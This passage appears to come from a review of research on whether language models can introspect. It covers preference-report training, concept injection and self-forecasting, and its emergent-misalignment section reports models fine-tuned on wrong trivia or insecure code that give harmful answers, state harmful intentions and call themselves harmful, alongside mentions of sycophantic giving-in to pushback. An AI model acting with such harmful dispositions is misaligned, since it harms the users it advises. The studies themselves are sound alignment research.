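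The trained models' answers correlated at .54 and .50 with the weights that governed their choices. Without the training, the correlations were near zero (.10 and −.01), so common sense doesn't explain the result. Practice in accurate reporting raised the correlations to about .75, even for choices it had not covered.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau tracked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the same kind of training. The model learned to act on the preferences before it could report them.

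| Stage of training | Choices and intended preferences | Choices and reported preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | .82 | .25 |
| Later | .92 | .83 |

The numbers are correlations. At the earlier stage, the model resembled Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, whose choices followed a pattern they could not report.

Atkinson and colleagues also measured how much each part of the added training contributed to the choices and to the reports. In models that reported accurately, the two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of .34, compared with .08 in models that did not. This suggests that accurate reports draw partly on the same stored information as the choices.

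However, the preferences belonged to characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who was choosing a washing machine. The models may have learned facts about Gregor that they could use in both tasks. Plunkett's team acknowledged that a report could come from stored knowledge rather than from watching a decision as it happens. Stored knowledge of one's own tendencies would still be enough for a good forecast.

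### Inserting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of clues in the text by changing a model's internal activity directly. His method, *concept injection*, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its internal activity just before it replies.
2. Subtract its average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for dust.
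3. Tell the model that researchers may insert thoughts into its mind, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the dust pattern to its activity while it reads the question and answers.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the thought correctly. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It reported no inserted thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions.

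If researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, a "yes" from such a model is very strong evidence of an injection. A "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%, because the model misses most injections.

To test what the model detects, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections, and still confused the two kinds of trial when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer. The models may therefore have detected only that something was unusual. Lindsey's own results are more favorable to private access, since Claude models could name an injected concept and still copy out the unrelated sentence they had been reading. Singh and colleagues could not run their version on Claude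 because only Anthropic can alter its internal activity.

Even perfect detection of a momentary state such as "dust" would not show that a model knows its own tendencies, because a tendency, such as giving in to pushback, is a pattern across many conversations. A detector of unusual states would be especially unhelpful, because a model's habitual behavior is not unusual for that model.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the human error. He inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intentional. It evidently treated a private state as evidence of why it had acted. This inference was reasonable, since a thought about bread would normally precede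 the word, but the conclusion was wrong.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report much simpler internal signals. Its results don't settle whether models have privileged access without such training, and it recommends training a separate model as an outsider to test this.

### Models that describe themselves as harmful

Some retraining changes both how a model behaves and how it describes itself. Training a model on a narrow fault, such as giving wrong answers to trivia questions, can make it harmful in many other ways, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1, using either wrong trivia answers or insecure code. They then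 retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were, whether the models said they would prefer harmful options in hypothetical situations, and how harmful the models rated themselves. The table gives averages on scales from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Wrong trivia | Then correct trivia | Insecure code | Then secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
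| Harmful answers | .71 | .43 | .39 | .24 |
| Harmful intentions | .92 | .09 | .19 | .05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | .62 | .14 | .36 | .23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings rose with the harmfulness of the answers (rank correlation .79). The prompts contained no examples of the models' behavior, so the models could not have inferred their ratings from such examples.

The correct trivia answers repaired the models' stated intentions and self-ratings much more than their behavior, which shows that self-ratings can improve while much of the harmful behavior remains. A person who sincerely resolved to improve but mostly carried on as before would show the same pattern. We can't measure the error by subtracting one row from another, because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers to each prompt.

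Vaugrante and colleagues did not compare the models' self-descriptions with outsiders' judgments of them, so their study did not test for privileged access. They accept that the models may only have learned to describe themselves as harmful. If training makes the assistant play a villain, for example, it will give harmful advice and call itself evil without checking that description against its behavior.

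### How a model could misuse a private signal

A model with no usable private signal can't give too much weight to one, though it can imitate people's confident talk. The sycophancy results and the counterfactual study suggest that current models often lack such a signal when they predict their own tendencies.

A model with a narrow signal could make the human error more literally than people do. If asked how often it would give in to pushback in 100 conversations, it might simulate the start of one reply, find a polite refusal, and predict that it would never give in. Its prediction of that one reply could be correct, just as a student's report of her intention can be, and its forecast could still be far too favorable.

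To distinguish imitation from misuse, researchers could train copies of a model to differ in how strongly they prefer helping. As in Plunkett's experiment, the copies would learn this preference only from examples of choices, and no prompt would state it. Each copy would forecast how often it would do a new good deed that required some sacrifice, and the researchers would measure how often it did. The rates in the table come from the earlier hypothetical class, where each extra point of intention raised the forecast by nine percentage points and the actual rate by four.

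| Strength of preference | Actual rate | Forecast, imitation only | Forecast, signal used well | Forecast, signal overweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 90% | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 35% | 90% | 35% | 50% |
| 8 | 47% | 90% | 47% | 77% |

Both the imitating model and the overweighting model are too optimistic on average, but only the overweighter's forecasts depend on the preference.

The researchers should also tell each copy how strong another copy's preference is and ask it to predict the other copy's behavior. If this forecast also rose by nine points for each point of preference, the model would be overestimating how much preferences affect behavior in general. If it rose by only four points, the model would be giving more weight to its own preference than to another's, as people seem to do with their own intentions.

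Training could also have taught the more helpful copies to describe themselves as generous, much as the GPT-4.1 models may have learned to call themselves harmful. To check this, the researchers could strengthen the internal pattern for the preference while a copy forecasts its behavior, but not when it later acts. A higher forecast would then depend on the model's state at that moment. If the same change raised its forecast for another copy just as much, however, it might only be making the model give higher numbers.
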